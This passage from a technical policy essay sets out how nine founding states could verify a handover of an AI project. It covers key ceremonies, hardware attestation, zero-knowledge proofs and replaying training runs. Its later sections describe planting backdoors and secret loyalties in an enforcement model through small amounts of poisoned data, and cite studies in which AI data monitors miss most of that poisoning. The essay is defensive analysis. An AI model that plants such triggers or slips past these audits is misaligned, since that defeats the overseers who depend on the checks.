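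The founders should therefore sign them jointly. Sakurai describes a similar arrangement, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations keep a shared public register of processors and their locations. They add a machine only after a majority vote, and the evidence can include members' visits and radio tags that reveal tampering. For the handover, six of the nine founders could sign a processor's certificate after their inspectors had watched technicians install the processor. They could withdraw the certificate at once if anything looked wrong, without waiting for the manufacturer.

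Joint custody has to begin before the project is ever alone with the machine, because a key stolen earlier would still work. Some Intel processors let the owner reset the information behind their keys, and the founders should do this in front of witnesses before registering the chip. The machine then needs the same seals and cameras as the locks, and a tamper-evident enclosure that covers both its memory and its processor. Monthly inspections would leave the project up to a month to use a stolen key. The founders can prevent this by letting a ruling take effect only after inspectors confirm that the seals were intact when the program issued it.

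If the founders required matching rulings from an Intel machine and an AMD machine, a false certificate from one company would not be enough to deceive them. This would do little against physical attacks, since the researchers' methods worked on both companies' chips, or against an American government that could put pressure on both. Arm, a British company, has a competing design, but Sakurai found no production hardware for it in September.

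The founders could also move the enforcement program out of the project's building. The program only has to issue a few rulings, so each founder could run a copy on its own machines, and the locks could require six matching answers. The project might object that a founder could then use the same physical attacks to steal the enforcement model's weights, a reasonable worry if the model came from the project's most advanced AI. A jointly guarded site in a neutral country would give both sides some protection. The main AI is too large to move so easily, and attestation of its machines will remain only as reliable as the guards around them.

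### Proving the calculation with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The project could use one to show that a ruling came from the approved enforcement model, while keeping the weights secret. It would first publish a commitment C, which works much like a hash and fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each document x and ruling r, it would then prove this:

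There are weights w such that commit(w) = C and model(w, x) = r.

The founders could check the proof on ordinary computers. They would have to trust the mathematics and the proof-checking software, but not the chip, its manufacturer or the building, so a stolen attestation key would be useless to the project.

Bicakci judged in April 2026 that producing such proofs still took too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. One of the best published results for a large language model comes from zkLLM, a system that researchers at the University of Waterloo presented in 2024. It took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, a calculation that a GPU normally finishes in less than a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

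A delay like that would rule out proofs for the main AI, which might answer millions of requests a day, but it matters much less for an enforcement model that makes a handful of rulings. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model a hundred times larger would need about 25 hours per pass on the same equipment, which would still fit within a week-long handover period. Memory could become a problem before time does, and long documents would require more of both. The founders should also test the exact version of the model that the proof covers, because proof systems usually replace a model's arithmetic with an approximation, which can slightly change its answers.

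Like attestation, a zero-knowledge proof cannot rule out a trigger in the approved weights, a false document or a spare copy of the main AI.

If the project gives the founders the enforcement model's weights, the founders can repeat every ruling on their own computers for far less money than a proof would cost. A proof is worth paying for only if the project keeps those weights secret.

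## Creating and splitting the keys in public view

In the running example, the project's encrypted weights can be decrypted only when six founders use their key shares together. The verifier can read the program that collects the shares and inspect the chips that act on them, but neither check shows whether somebody copied the whole key before the founders received their shares. A founder can't tell from its own share, which looks the same whether or not the key was copied. The evidence has to come from how the founders created the key, so they should create it in a key ceremony, a recorded procedure in front of witnesses.

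### How one key becomes nine shares

The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial whose highest power is t − 1. In Shamir's method, the secret is the polynomial's value at zero, and the shares are other points on the curve.

Here is a small example with five shares and a threshold of three. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is 7, and the person splitting it picks the other two coefficients, 4 and 1, at random:

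f(x) = 7 + 4x + x²

The five shares are f(1) = 12, f(2) = 2, f(3) = 11, f(4) = 5 and f(5) = 1. Any three of them recover the secret. For the first three holders, the formula is:

secret = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 36 − 6 + 11 = 41, which leaves 7

Together, the first two holders know only that the secret is 30 + f(3). Since f(3) is equally likely to be any of the 17 possible numbers, so is the secret. Two shares therefore reveal nothing about it, however much computing power the holders have. Real keys work the same way, with a prime number of about 77 digits in place of 17.

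### Six can act and four can block

The polynomial's highest power is five, so any six of the nine founders can open the weights, and any four can prevent this by withholding their shares. There are 84 possible groups of six and 126 possible groups of four.

These numbers assume that the founders decide separately. The United States and the four English-speaking founders that share intelligence with it hold five of the nine shares, and MacAskill chose them in Forethought's note partly because they share intelligence. Such close cooperation is useful for a secret project, but it makes a split key less secure. If those four followed the United States, the five could stop the handover with one more share than they need, and would need only one more founder to open the weights early.

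Changing the threshold can't fix this, because even the most balanced choice, five of nine, would let the five allies both block the handover and open the weights. The founders would have to add holders from outside the bloc. With eleven shares and a threshold of six, the five allies would be one share short of doing either, and with thirteen shares and a threshold of seven they would be two short. The United States might object to giving shares to countries it trusts less, but the verifier should at least tell the recipients that the original arrangement prevents a blockade only if two of Washington's four allies are willing to defy it. With one defector, the bloc would still have four shares, which is enough to block.

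### The machine that makes the key

Suppose the project sets up one computer to create the key, split it, write the shares to nine smartcards and then erase its disk. Every card works, but the computer briefly held the whole key, and whoever ran it could have kept a copy. That person could then use the key without meeting the threshold that binds everyone else.

The operator could also hand out bad shares. If Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands received points that were not on the curve, the other five founders would hold the only valid shares. Opening the weights takes six, so they would stay locked on handover day. Combining six shares beforehand would test whether the key works, but it would also put the whole key on one machine again.

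### A key that nobody ever holds

Distributed key generation removes the operator. Each founder makes a secret of its own and splits it among all nine, and the real key is the sum of the nine secrets, which nobody calculates. It works like this:

1. Each founder picks a random polynomial whose highest power is five.
2. It calculates nine points on the polynomial, keeps one and gives one privately to each of the other founders.
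3. Each founder adds up the nine numbers it now has. The total is its share of the real key.

This works because adding polynomials gives another polynomial. With three founders, a threshold of two and the same remainders as before, the founders might pick the lines 3 + 5x, 8 + 2x and 4 + 6x. Their sum is 15 + 13x, so the key is 15. The second founder receives the values at x = 2, which are 13, 12 and 16. These add up to 41, which leaves a remainder of 7. The summed line gives the same result at x = 2, since 15 + 13 × 2 is also 41. The second founder therefore has a correct share of the key without having seen the key itself.

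A cheat could still send somebody a wrong number in the second step. Paul Feldman published a remedy in 1987, which uses the one-way multiplication behind Dual EC for an honest purpose. With a fixed elliptic-curve point G, each founder publishes its six coefficients in disguise, as A₀ = a₀ × G, A₁ = a₁ × G and so on up to A₅. If Japan is holder number 7 and receives the number s, it checks that:

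s × G = A₀ + 7 × A₁ + 7² × A₂ + … + 7⁵ × A₅

If the two sides differ, Japan complains publicly and the sender has to publish the disputed number so that everyone can repeat the check. If the number fails, the founders throw out the sender's whole contribution. If it passes, Japan uses the number. The founders therefore find out about a bad share during the ceremony rather than on handover day.

Rosario Gennaro and colleagues found a subtler problem in 1999. In a simple version of the method, a dishonest participant can wait to see the others' disguised numbers, calculate what the final key would look like, and get itself thrown out if it prefers the result without its contribution. This gives it some influence over the key but doesn't let it learn the key. Their improved version fixes the list of participants before anyone can see the numbers that determine the key, and lets the others reconstruct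 the contribution of anyone who drops out later. The founders should use a version with this protection.

The founders never need to assemble the key to use it, either. The encrypted file contains a point R, and opening the file requires key × R. Each of six founders multiplies R by its own share, and a formula like the one in the first example combines the six results. A dishonest machine that collects these results can open that one file but cannot recover the key. Distributed generation does not protect against copies of the weights made before encryption or after decryption.

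The method also has to stay secure for as long as the interim arrangement lasts, which could be until 2045 under MacAskill's draft treaty. Feldman's check relies on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, and somebody who copied the encrypted weights today could wait for one. Quantum-resistant encryption exists, but split-key versions of it are newer and have had less scrutiny. The founders could combine conventional and quantum-resistant encryption, so that an attacker would have to break both.

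### The internet's root key

The best-documented key ceremony protects the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let a computer check that nobody altered an answer on the way. The root key is at the top of the chain of signatures. An affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key as part of a set of functions called IANA.

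The key is inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that creates keys and signs with them internally. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) describes how at least seven people in four roles have to cooperate to use it:

- A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
- Two safe security controllers, one from each of two pairs, give access to the modules and to the safe that holds the deposit boxes.
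- Three of seven crypto officers unlock their deposit boxes with their own metal keys and take out the credentials that activate the module.

The crypto officers are volunteers from the internet community who don't work for ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that holds a second key for signing the root's everyday contents. Nobody may help control both keys.

IANA keeps encrypted backups of the root key at two or more sites. Another seven outsiders hold shares of the key that decrypts them, and any five shares are enough to rebuild that key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires these outsiders to prove every year that they still have their shares. If anyone loses track of a backup while moving a new key between sites, IANA must treat the new key as compromised and never use it. The founders should adopt both rules.

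Outsiders can check much of the procedure. For the ceremony of 26 April 2024, which created the current root key, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* provides the script, camera footage, the key-generation log, and the signing computer's complete operating system with its hash. The rules give every smartcard the PIN 11223344. This published weakness is much less worrying than a secret one would be, because nobody depends on the PIN for security. Foley (2024) records in *KSK Ceremony 52 Debrief Notes* that when a participant asked what use a PIN was if the script printed it, the organisers replied that they would avoid having one if they could, because they rely on physical security to protect the cards.

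IANA chose its combinations of people so that a group able to misuse the key would turn up less than once in a million cases, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The same calculation for six or more of nine founders gives about 1.2 in a million. But it treats each person's honesty as independent. If the five allied founders always act together, with a 5% chance that the bloc is dishonest and a 5% chance for each of the other four, the chance of a group that can secretly open the weights is:

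0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 0.9%

That is about 8,000 times higher, with the same nine founders and the same threshold.

### What went wrong, and how the key changed

IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that a lock on a safe was found broken during routine maintenance in February 2020, the day before a ceremony. A locksmith had to drill the safe open. A participant wrote in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that this took two days, though the organisers had expected it to take a few hours. The manufacturer recommended drilling, and anyone left alone with the safe for a weekend could have done the same, so a safe mainly gives guards and cameras time to detect a break-in.

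The pandemic caused a more serious departure two months later. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reported that most of the outsiders could not travel, so four of them sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who stood in for them. When the organisers first raised such options, Sergey Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the system. He had a point, because one organisation's staff temporarily had access to four keys, and three were enough to activate the module. The ceremony was at least public, and the staff followed a plan that outsiders had been able to criticise in advance. The founders should write their emergency plan before they need it, and it should forbid any founder to lend its share to the project.

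At the same ceremony, staff signed nine months' worth of material instead of the usual three so they would not have to meet again soon. IANA's policy lets it hold such signatures back and release them over time. That was sensible for the internet, but in a handover, orders signed in advance would let the project act later without asking any share holder. The verifier should ask for a list of everything the founders' keys have signed.

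Independent auditors found no exceptions in the root key's controls for the year to November 2025, the sixteenth clean result in a row, according to IANA (2026). Those results include 2020, when a safe was drilled and keys were borrowed. An audit can still be clean after such events because auditors test whether an organisation followed its controls, including those for emergencies.

The internet changed its root key for only the second time at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. IANA had created a replacement in April 2023, but the company that made its security modules was ending production, as ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains, so IANA made another key a year later on a different company's modules. It published that key in January 2025 to give computers around the world time to learn it. Before the change, more than 95% of the systems that report their status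 had learned it, according to ICANN. Four days after the change, ICANN announced that it had gone to plan, although some systems had been affected and ICANN was still assessing those reports, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, and IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists its deletion for 29 April.

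The handover locks will also need new keys eventually, perhaps because a founder leaves or a supplier closes. A lock that isn't updated would keep accepting the old key or stop working altogether. The founders should publish a new key long before it takes effect and check every lock before then.

They should depart from the root key ceremony in how they generate the key. The ceremony's thresholds control who can use a module, but the module creates the whole root key by itself. Viewers of the footage see people, cards and screens, and have to trust the manufacturer about what happens inside the device. That may be acceptable when no participant is under particular suspicion. For the handover, each of the nine founders could have a module, and these modules, made by several manufacturers, could create the key together through distributed key generation.

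### Ceremonies in which one honest participant is enough

Some zero-knowledge proof systems, which the project might use to prove that a ruling came from the approved enforcement model, need a different kind of ceremony. Before anyone can make proofs, somebody must publish a list of points calculated from a secret number τ (tau):

τ × G, τ² × G, τ³ × G, …

The list is safe to publish. But anyone who knows τ can produce convincing proofs of false statements, so a project that knew it could "prove" that the enforcement model had ruled against a handover. To prevent this, participants build the list in turns. The first picks a secret s₁ and uses it as τ. The second picks s₂ and multiplies the first point by s₂, the second by s₂², and so on. After n participants:

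τ = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Anyone can check from the published points that each participant did the multiplication correctly. Working out τ requires every participant's secret, so if just one participant destroys theirs, nobody can recover τ, even if all the others conspire.

Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses such proofs to hide the amounts people pay, held its first ceremony in October 2016 with six participants in different places. They did the secret calculations on computers that were never connected to a network, moved data on DVDs, and destroyed the computers afterwards. Edward Snowden took part under a false name, and his role became public in 2022. Two more rounds in 2018, for an improved version of Zcash, had about 90 participants each. Ethereum's 2023 ceremony, for a system that makes it cheaper to store data, was open to anyone with a web browser and collected 141,416 contributions.

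That figure overstates the number of people, since some probably contributed more than once, but this hardly matters because one honest contribution is enough. A sceptic who took part and destroyed their secret wouldn't have to rely on anyone else's honesty. Each founder, the verifier and any interested member of the public could do the same for the handover. The key to the weights can't be protected this well, because the founders want six of them to be able to use it, so at least four founders have to be honest.

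### A careful ceremony with a flaw in its published record

Zcash's first ceremony still left a way to forge money. It followed a procedure from an academic paper that first appeared in 2013. Under this procedure, participants calculated some values that users of the system did not need, and the ceremony's public transcript included them. Anyone who downloaded the transcript could have used these values to turn a valid proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another, and so create Zcash out of nothing.

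Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, noticed this in March 2018. By then the transcript had been public for more than a year, and the recipe for more than four. Expert reviewers, outside auditors and the developers of other currencies based on Zcash had all missed it. The company took the transcript offline, included a fix in an upgrade that October, and disclosed the flaw in February 2019. It had found no evidence that anyone had forged coins, but it could not be completely certain because Zcash hides amounts.

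This could happen even if all six participants were honest and destroyed their secrets perfectly, and hours of footage would have shown nothing wrong. The paper had no complete proof that its version of the method was secure, and a reviewer could have noticed that. The founders should insist on a proof for the exact version of the method they use, preferably one checked by machine. They should also have someone explain what each published value is for, and remove any value that has no use. Zcash has since adopted a proof system that needs no secret τ, which is the better solution where it is practical.

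### Why nobody can prove that a secret is gone

A participant who claims to have destroyed a secret might show a wiped disk, a signed log or a crushed computer, but so could one who copied the secret first. That participant can delete the original in whatever way the verifier asks and still keep the copy, so inspecting the original afterwards cannot reveal whether a copy exists.

Researchers have found ways around this only in special cases. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed that a verifier could send a small device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then ask for the data back. A device that returns the data has no room left for the old secret, but a copy could have left the device earlier. In 2020, Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed that someone holding an encrypted message stored in quantum particles could prove that they had deleted it, because nobody can copy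 an unknown quantum state. This method doesn't work for the founders' keys, which ordinary computers store as ordinary numbers that can be copied.

IANA deals with this partly by making old keys useless. It destroyed four retired security modules at ceremonies in April and August 2026, and viewers could confirm this, but only for those four devices. Revoking the old root key will matter more, because up-to-date systems will ignore its signatures even if somebody kept a copy. The founders can also revoke the project's signing keys by having the locks reject them. Revocation won't work for the key to the weights, because an old decryption key will always open an old encrypted file. Replacing that key helps only if every old copy of the file has been deleted, which nobody can prove either.

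Creating the key jointly is therefore much better than creating it on one machine and destroying that machine in front of witnesses. The witnesses have to trust that the operator didn't copy the key first. When the founders create the key jointly, a founder that trusts itself and any three others knows that nobody else can have assembled the key, because at most five founders could be dishonest, too few to assemble it.

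The founders can also limit the damage from theft by refreshing their shares, perhaps once a year. They repeat the distributed procedure with polynomials whose value at zero is 0, and each adds the result to its existing share. The key stays the same, but new shares can't be combined with old ones, so a spy who steals three shares one year and three the next can't reconstruct it. Six old shares still could, so at least four founders have to erase theirs. Each founder can do this at home without proving it to anyone.

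### Random numbers and ceremony software

All these methods assume that the participants' secrets are unpredictable. In 2006 a Debian programmer removed a line of code that seemed to be causing warnings. For nearly two years, computers running Debian and systems based on it produced keys that looked normal but came from only about 32,000 possibilities for each common type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. In 2017 Matus Nemec and colleagues found that chips from the German company Infineon had been making a common kind of key in a way that left a detectable pattern and made the keys far easier to break. Although the chips had passed official security certification, Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards that used them.

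A verifier can't detect this kind of fault by looking at one key, but the founders can avoid relying on a chip by each bringing their own dice. A hundred throws of a die give about 258 bits of randomness, enough for one 256-bit number. In one of the 2018 Zcash rounds, two participants got their randomness from a Geiger counter and a piece of radioactive graphite from Chernobyl, which they took up in a small plane. Because distributed generation adds the nine contributions together, one founder with good random numbers protects the key even if the other eight contributions are predictable. This protection would fail if a faulty generator had also produced the keys that encrypt messages between founders, since an eavesdropper could then read the good founder's points. It would be safer for the founders to meet and hand the points over in person.

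Using dice does not protect the keys from malicious software. All six participants in the first Zcash ceremony ran the same program, so a hidden change to it could have let an attacker steal all six secrets. For Ethereum's ceremony, several teams wrote separate programs. The founders should commission at least three programs from teams in different countries, and check how each was built with the same methods they use for the release program.

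They should also design the programs to take all their randomness from the dice and turn it into a polynomial by a published formula, so that the same throws always produce the same result. After the ceremony, each founder can enter its real throws into a second program on another offline machine and compare the disguised coefficients with those it published. If the first program secretly replaced the dice with numbers that the project knew, the coefficients won't match. A doctored program could still follow the formula and hide a copy of the secret on a memory stick or in a radio signal, so the machines need to have no radios, and nothing should leave the room except what the script lists.

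### A checklist for the nine founders

The order of the steps matters because a mistake in an early step can undermine every later one. The verifier should have the right to stop the ceremony at any step, and a restart should begin with new dice throws.

| Step | What the founders do | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the holders | Set the number of shares and the threshold, counting close allies as one bloc | A bloc that can open or block by itself; a holder whose staff or money comes from the project |
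| 2. Publish the method | Release the exact recipe, with a security proof and a reason for every constant and published value | An unexplained number; a value that nobody needs |
| 3. Fix the software | Build three independent programs and sign their hashes | A late change; a hash that does not match; pressure to use only one program |
| 4. Get the machines | Each founder buys its own, from different makers, and removes the radios | Equipment from the project; a broken seal; a machine that somebody left unattended |
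| 5. Rehearse | Enter the same practice dice throws in every program and compare the results | Different results; a request to skip the rehearsal |
| 6. Create the secrets | Throw dice on camera with the numbers out of view, then lock in each contribution before seeing anyone else's | A founder that waits for the others or withdraws after seeing their numbers |
| 7. Exchange and check shares | Hand over the points in person and run Feldman's check on each | Repeated complaints about one sender; a request to collect the points on a central computer |
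| 8. Test the shares | Have two overlapping groups of six open a harmless file, so that all nine shares get used | A group that fails; a proposal to assemble the whole key |
| 9. Encrypt the weights | Compare the public key in all nine capitals, then encrypt the weights with it in front of inspectors | A different public key in one capital; a second key that also opens the file |
| 10. Store the shares | Keep them in sealed bags at separate sites, prove possession every year and refresh them | A missing share; one courier carrying several; orders signed in advance |
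| 11. Publish the record | Have outside experts review the files, then release them with the footage | A gap in the footage; a file withheld without a reason that all nine accept |

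## Checking how the enforcement model was trained

Attestation can show that a machine is using the approved enforcement model, but the founders still need a reason to approve it. Since they can't read its weights like source code, they have to test the finished model and check how the project made it. The history is useful because the project could have introduced a hidden trigger or loyalty through the training data, an altered training program, a starting model that already had it, or later edits to the weights.

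### Recording a training run so that others can repeat it

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicts them, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If two people start from the same state with the same program and the same batch, they should get the same result, apart from rounding. A verifier can therefore rerun part of the training and compare the results.

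Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested checking large training runs this way, by rerunning only selected segments. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built a working version for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. In the running example, the procedure would be:

1. Before training starts, the project gives the founders hashes of the data, the program, its settings and the starting weights.
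2. During training, the project hashes every step and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything the next step depends on. This includes the weights, the state of the random number generator, the program's place in the data, and the running averages it uses to set the size of each adjustment.
3. When training ends, the project combines all the hashes into one and gives it to the founders. It can no longer change the record unnoticed.
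4. Only then does the verifier choose segments, using random numbers that nobody could have predicted earlier.
5. For each segment, the project hands over the preceding checkpoint and the data. The verifier checks both against the hashes, reruns the segment on its own machines and compares the results.

Xia and colleagues tried this on a model with 7 billion parameters (individual weights), which they trained for 100 steps. They planted two false reports and one skipped update. The verifier drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, which contained one of the false reports. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught them too. Training took about six minutes and the random audit about two and a half.

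A dishonest project could still invent a whole record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that it could declare that the run began with the finished weights. To prevent this, they propose calculating the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data. Changing one character in one document would then change both, so a project that had trained on a secret dataset could not work backwards to an innocent one that led to the same weights.

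The formula includes a number that the trainer chooses, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. For the handover, the founders should choose that number themselves, with dice, after the project has committed to the data, so they have to be involved before training begins. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because those attempts don't exist in advance. For that stage, the verifier would have to rerun the model's attempts as well as the adjustments that followed.

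### Why a sample of segments is not enough

As with the hardware locks, a random sample can easily miss a small amount of tampering. If the verifier checks ten of 200 steps, the chance of checking at least one bad step is 41% if the project tampered with ten steps, 23% if it tampered with five and 5% if it tampered with one. Checking the steps after a bad one doesn't reveal the tampering. It affects every later version of the model, but the program calculated each later step correctly from the altered weights, so those steps pass.

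This is a serious weakness because a backdoor may need very little data. Banerjee and Aarne report an experiment by Souly and colleagues (2025) in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents total roughly 290,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

For comparison, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) trained OPEN-1B, a small language model from the company Gensyn, on 400 billion tokens, about 4.7 million per step, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The run therefore had about 85,000 steps, or 850 segments between checkpoints. All 250 documents would fit into a small part of one step, although they might work less well there than spread out. A verifier that reran 85 of the 850 segments would have a 90% chance of missing that step.

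Looking for suspicious steps can save time but is easier to evade. ReplayAudit mostly checks steps with unusual reported figures. Xia and colleagues tested this with planted changes, and used their knowledge of those changes to set the number of checks. It cut audit time by 49% and 67% when the change was to the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, but made the audit 38% slower when the change was a skipped update, which didn't stand out. The project supplies the reported figures, and if it were hiding a change, it would choose one that looks ordinary.

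Choi and colleagues developed another cheap test, based on the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. For each example, the verifier calculates:

memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

This measure should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example. The new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the training, and they detect invented checkpoints and skipped data. But they can't detect extra data, because the verifier can't measure the model's error on a document it doesn't know exists. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

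The founders should therefore rerun the entire training of the enforcement model. This takes at least as much computation as the original run, but they can divide the work, because each segment starts from its own checkpoint and can run in parallel. At least two founders that are not close allies should rerun each segment.

If a founder gets a different result, others can check its claim using the method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024). The two sides compare hashes from halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the disagreement is in the second half, and if not, it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed section until they find the first step on which they differ. For 85,000 steps this takes about 17 comparisons, and a neutral judge then has to rerun only that one step.

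### Why two honest runs can differ

All of this assumes that an honest rerun gives the same weights. Ordinarily it doesn't, because of the rounding differences that also complicate Cankaya's scheme. Suppose that a computer keeps four digits:

(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1000 + 0.4 = 1000

1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1000 + 0.8 = 1001

In the first line, each 0.4 disappears in rounding. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processing units, and different types of GPU split them differently. The effect is worse in training than in a single ruling by the model, because each training step builds on the last, so the differences grow.

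One answer is to accept results that are close enough, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do with their system, AFTune, in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. The attacks on weights that they tried needed changes far larger than normal rounding differences, so AFTune could tell the two apart, but this finding covers only those attacks. Xia and colleagues insist on identical results, because a patient attacker might add up many small changes that each fall within the tolerance. The founders should also require identical results, since a hash either matches or doesn't, while a tolerance would leave room for dispute.

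Srivastava and colleagues got identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU by calculating with extra digits and then rounding. Sometimes a number fell so close to a rounding boundary that two GPUs would round it in opposite directions, so the trainer recorded the direction and the auditor copied it. The auditor needed at most about 25 such corrections per step. A dishonest trainer could choose the directions to suit itself, but the researchers argue that this would not give it enough control to plant a particular backdoor.

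Donaghy and colleagues went further and fixed the order of every sum in advance, along with the random numbers and the order of the data. Anyone can now rerun any step of OPEN-1B's main training on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get the same result to the last bit. This made training slower, as the table shows.

| Work | Largest model tested | Match required | Extra time for the trainer | Who has to see the weights |
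|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters | Identical, on three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20–40% | The auditor |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion | Identical, on the same type of GPU | 13–50%, measured at 7 billion | The auditor |
| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion | Within a small tolerance | 11–36%, measured at 8 and 14 billion | An isolated program on the trainer's premises |
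| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | Identical, on several makers' hardware | About five times as long in total | Anyone |

Making training exactly repeatable on one type of GPU slows it down less than it used to. According to *DASH* (2026), which describes a faster way to do part of the repeatable calculation, companies increasingly make repeatable training their standard practice. Much of the slowdown comes from attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. In *FoldAttention*, Achanta (2026) reports that existing repeatable versions of the attention calculation used in training lose up to 38% of their speed. His version rounds the partial results to whole numbers on a shared scale before adding them, so the order of addition doesn't change the total. On an NVIDIA H100, it ran about 5% faster than the best ordinary version.

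Repeating the training on different makers' hardware is still expensive, but it is more useful to the founders. If the project and the verifier use the same type of chip, and somebody has tampered with its design, both runs could contain the same alteration and still match. Nine governments using one compiler would have the same problem. The founders also need to inspect the software that makes the runs repeatable. Gensyn's library is proprietary, so they would have to get its source code or write their own.

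### When the project will not show the weights

A full rerun reveals the weights, data and training methods to the verifier, so the project may refuse it. AFTune was designed for companies that want to keep these private. It divides the training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps, and records hashes of what enters and leaves each block. The client picks blocks to check, and a trusted execution environment on the company's machines reruns them and reports only whether they passed.

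In a handover, that environment would be in the project's building, so it would need the same joint custody as the machines that issue the rulings. Storage is another obstacle, because AFTune kept between 131 and 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples on its two largest models. At the lower rate, a million examples would need about 64,000 gigabytes, which is manageable for fine-tuning but not for the initial training on a large part of the internet.

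Zero-knowledge proofs don't solve this yet. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses test material, and the trainer proves how well the model does on it without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. But the proof only certifies the model's performance, not how it was trained. Liang and colleagues think that proving the whole training process would take too much computation for models of this kind.

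### A true record of harmful data

If the founders rerun every step, starting from random weights, and every hash matches, they know the record is true, meaning the project didn't train on undeclared documents, skip steps or edit the weights afterwards. The declared documents could still be harmful. If the project included 250 malicious documents in the dataset and hashed them with the rest, an honest rerun would reproduce the backdoor exactly. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from what their system can detect.

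The record also has to cover the models that came before the enforcement model. The project would probably make the enforcement model by fine-tuning a larger, general model, and rerunning the fine-tuning would not reveal any loyalty the general model already had. AFTune, for example, assumes that the original model can be trusted. The founders therefore need the general model's training records too, although rerunning that training would cost far more. If other AI systems wrote some of the training data, the record should also cover how those systems were trained. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each item, and the source and date of everything taken from the internet.

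### What an inspection of the data can find

Somebody therefore has to read the training data, and for a large dataset that means using AI. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this approach with models they had trained to favour a particular politician in certain situations. They mixed the conversations that taught the loyalty with ordinary ones in different proportions. They then drew 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked an AI monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how worrying each one was on a scale from 1 to 5.

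| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | How many of those were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger call dataset monitoring a primary line of defence, and they are right that a single confirmed find would justify an investigation. But the counts are so small that five out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 92%, and one out of three with anything from 6% to 79%. The monitor also probably missed many poisoned conversations, since a random sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12 and only five got the top score.

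The test was easy in other ways. The poisoned conversations encouraged extreme acts such as political violence, which a monitor should notice, and they made up at least 3% of the data. If 250 malicious documents were hidden among 100 million, a random sample of 100 would have a 0.025% chance of including one. An AI monitor could read all 100 million, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, people would have to look through about 100,000 documents to find at most 250 malicious ones.

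In the same study, a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase produced a fixed reply, took fewer than 900 training examples to work every time. The secret loyalty took about 60,000 and worked only 70% of the time. A loyalty that requires the model to recognise many situations and act on somebody's behalf may need far more poisoned data than a backdoor triggered by a password, which would make the loyalty easier to find in the data. But an attacker could block the handover with the simpler kind, by training the enforcement model to rule against it whenever a particular phrase appears.

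Subtler poisoning of the training data may be impossible to find by reading it. Banerjee and Aarne describe work by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who found that when a model with some trait writes harmless-looking material unrelated to that trait, a second model trained on the material can pick up the trait. This works only if both models were built from the same original model, so the founders should refuse any training data written by a model that shares the enforcement model's origin.

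That rule won't stop every attack of this kind. Draganov and colleagues (2026) produced poisoned datasets that got past data-level defences even when the defender knew exactly what the attack was meant to achieve. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either method. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against careless poisoning, but weak evidence against poisoning by a project with better AI than the verifier's.

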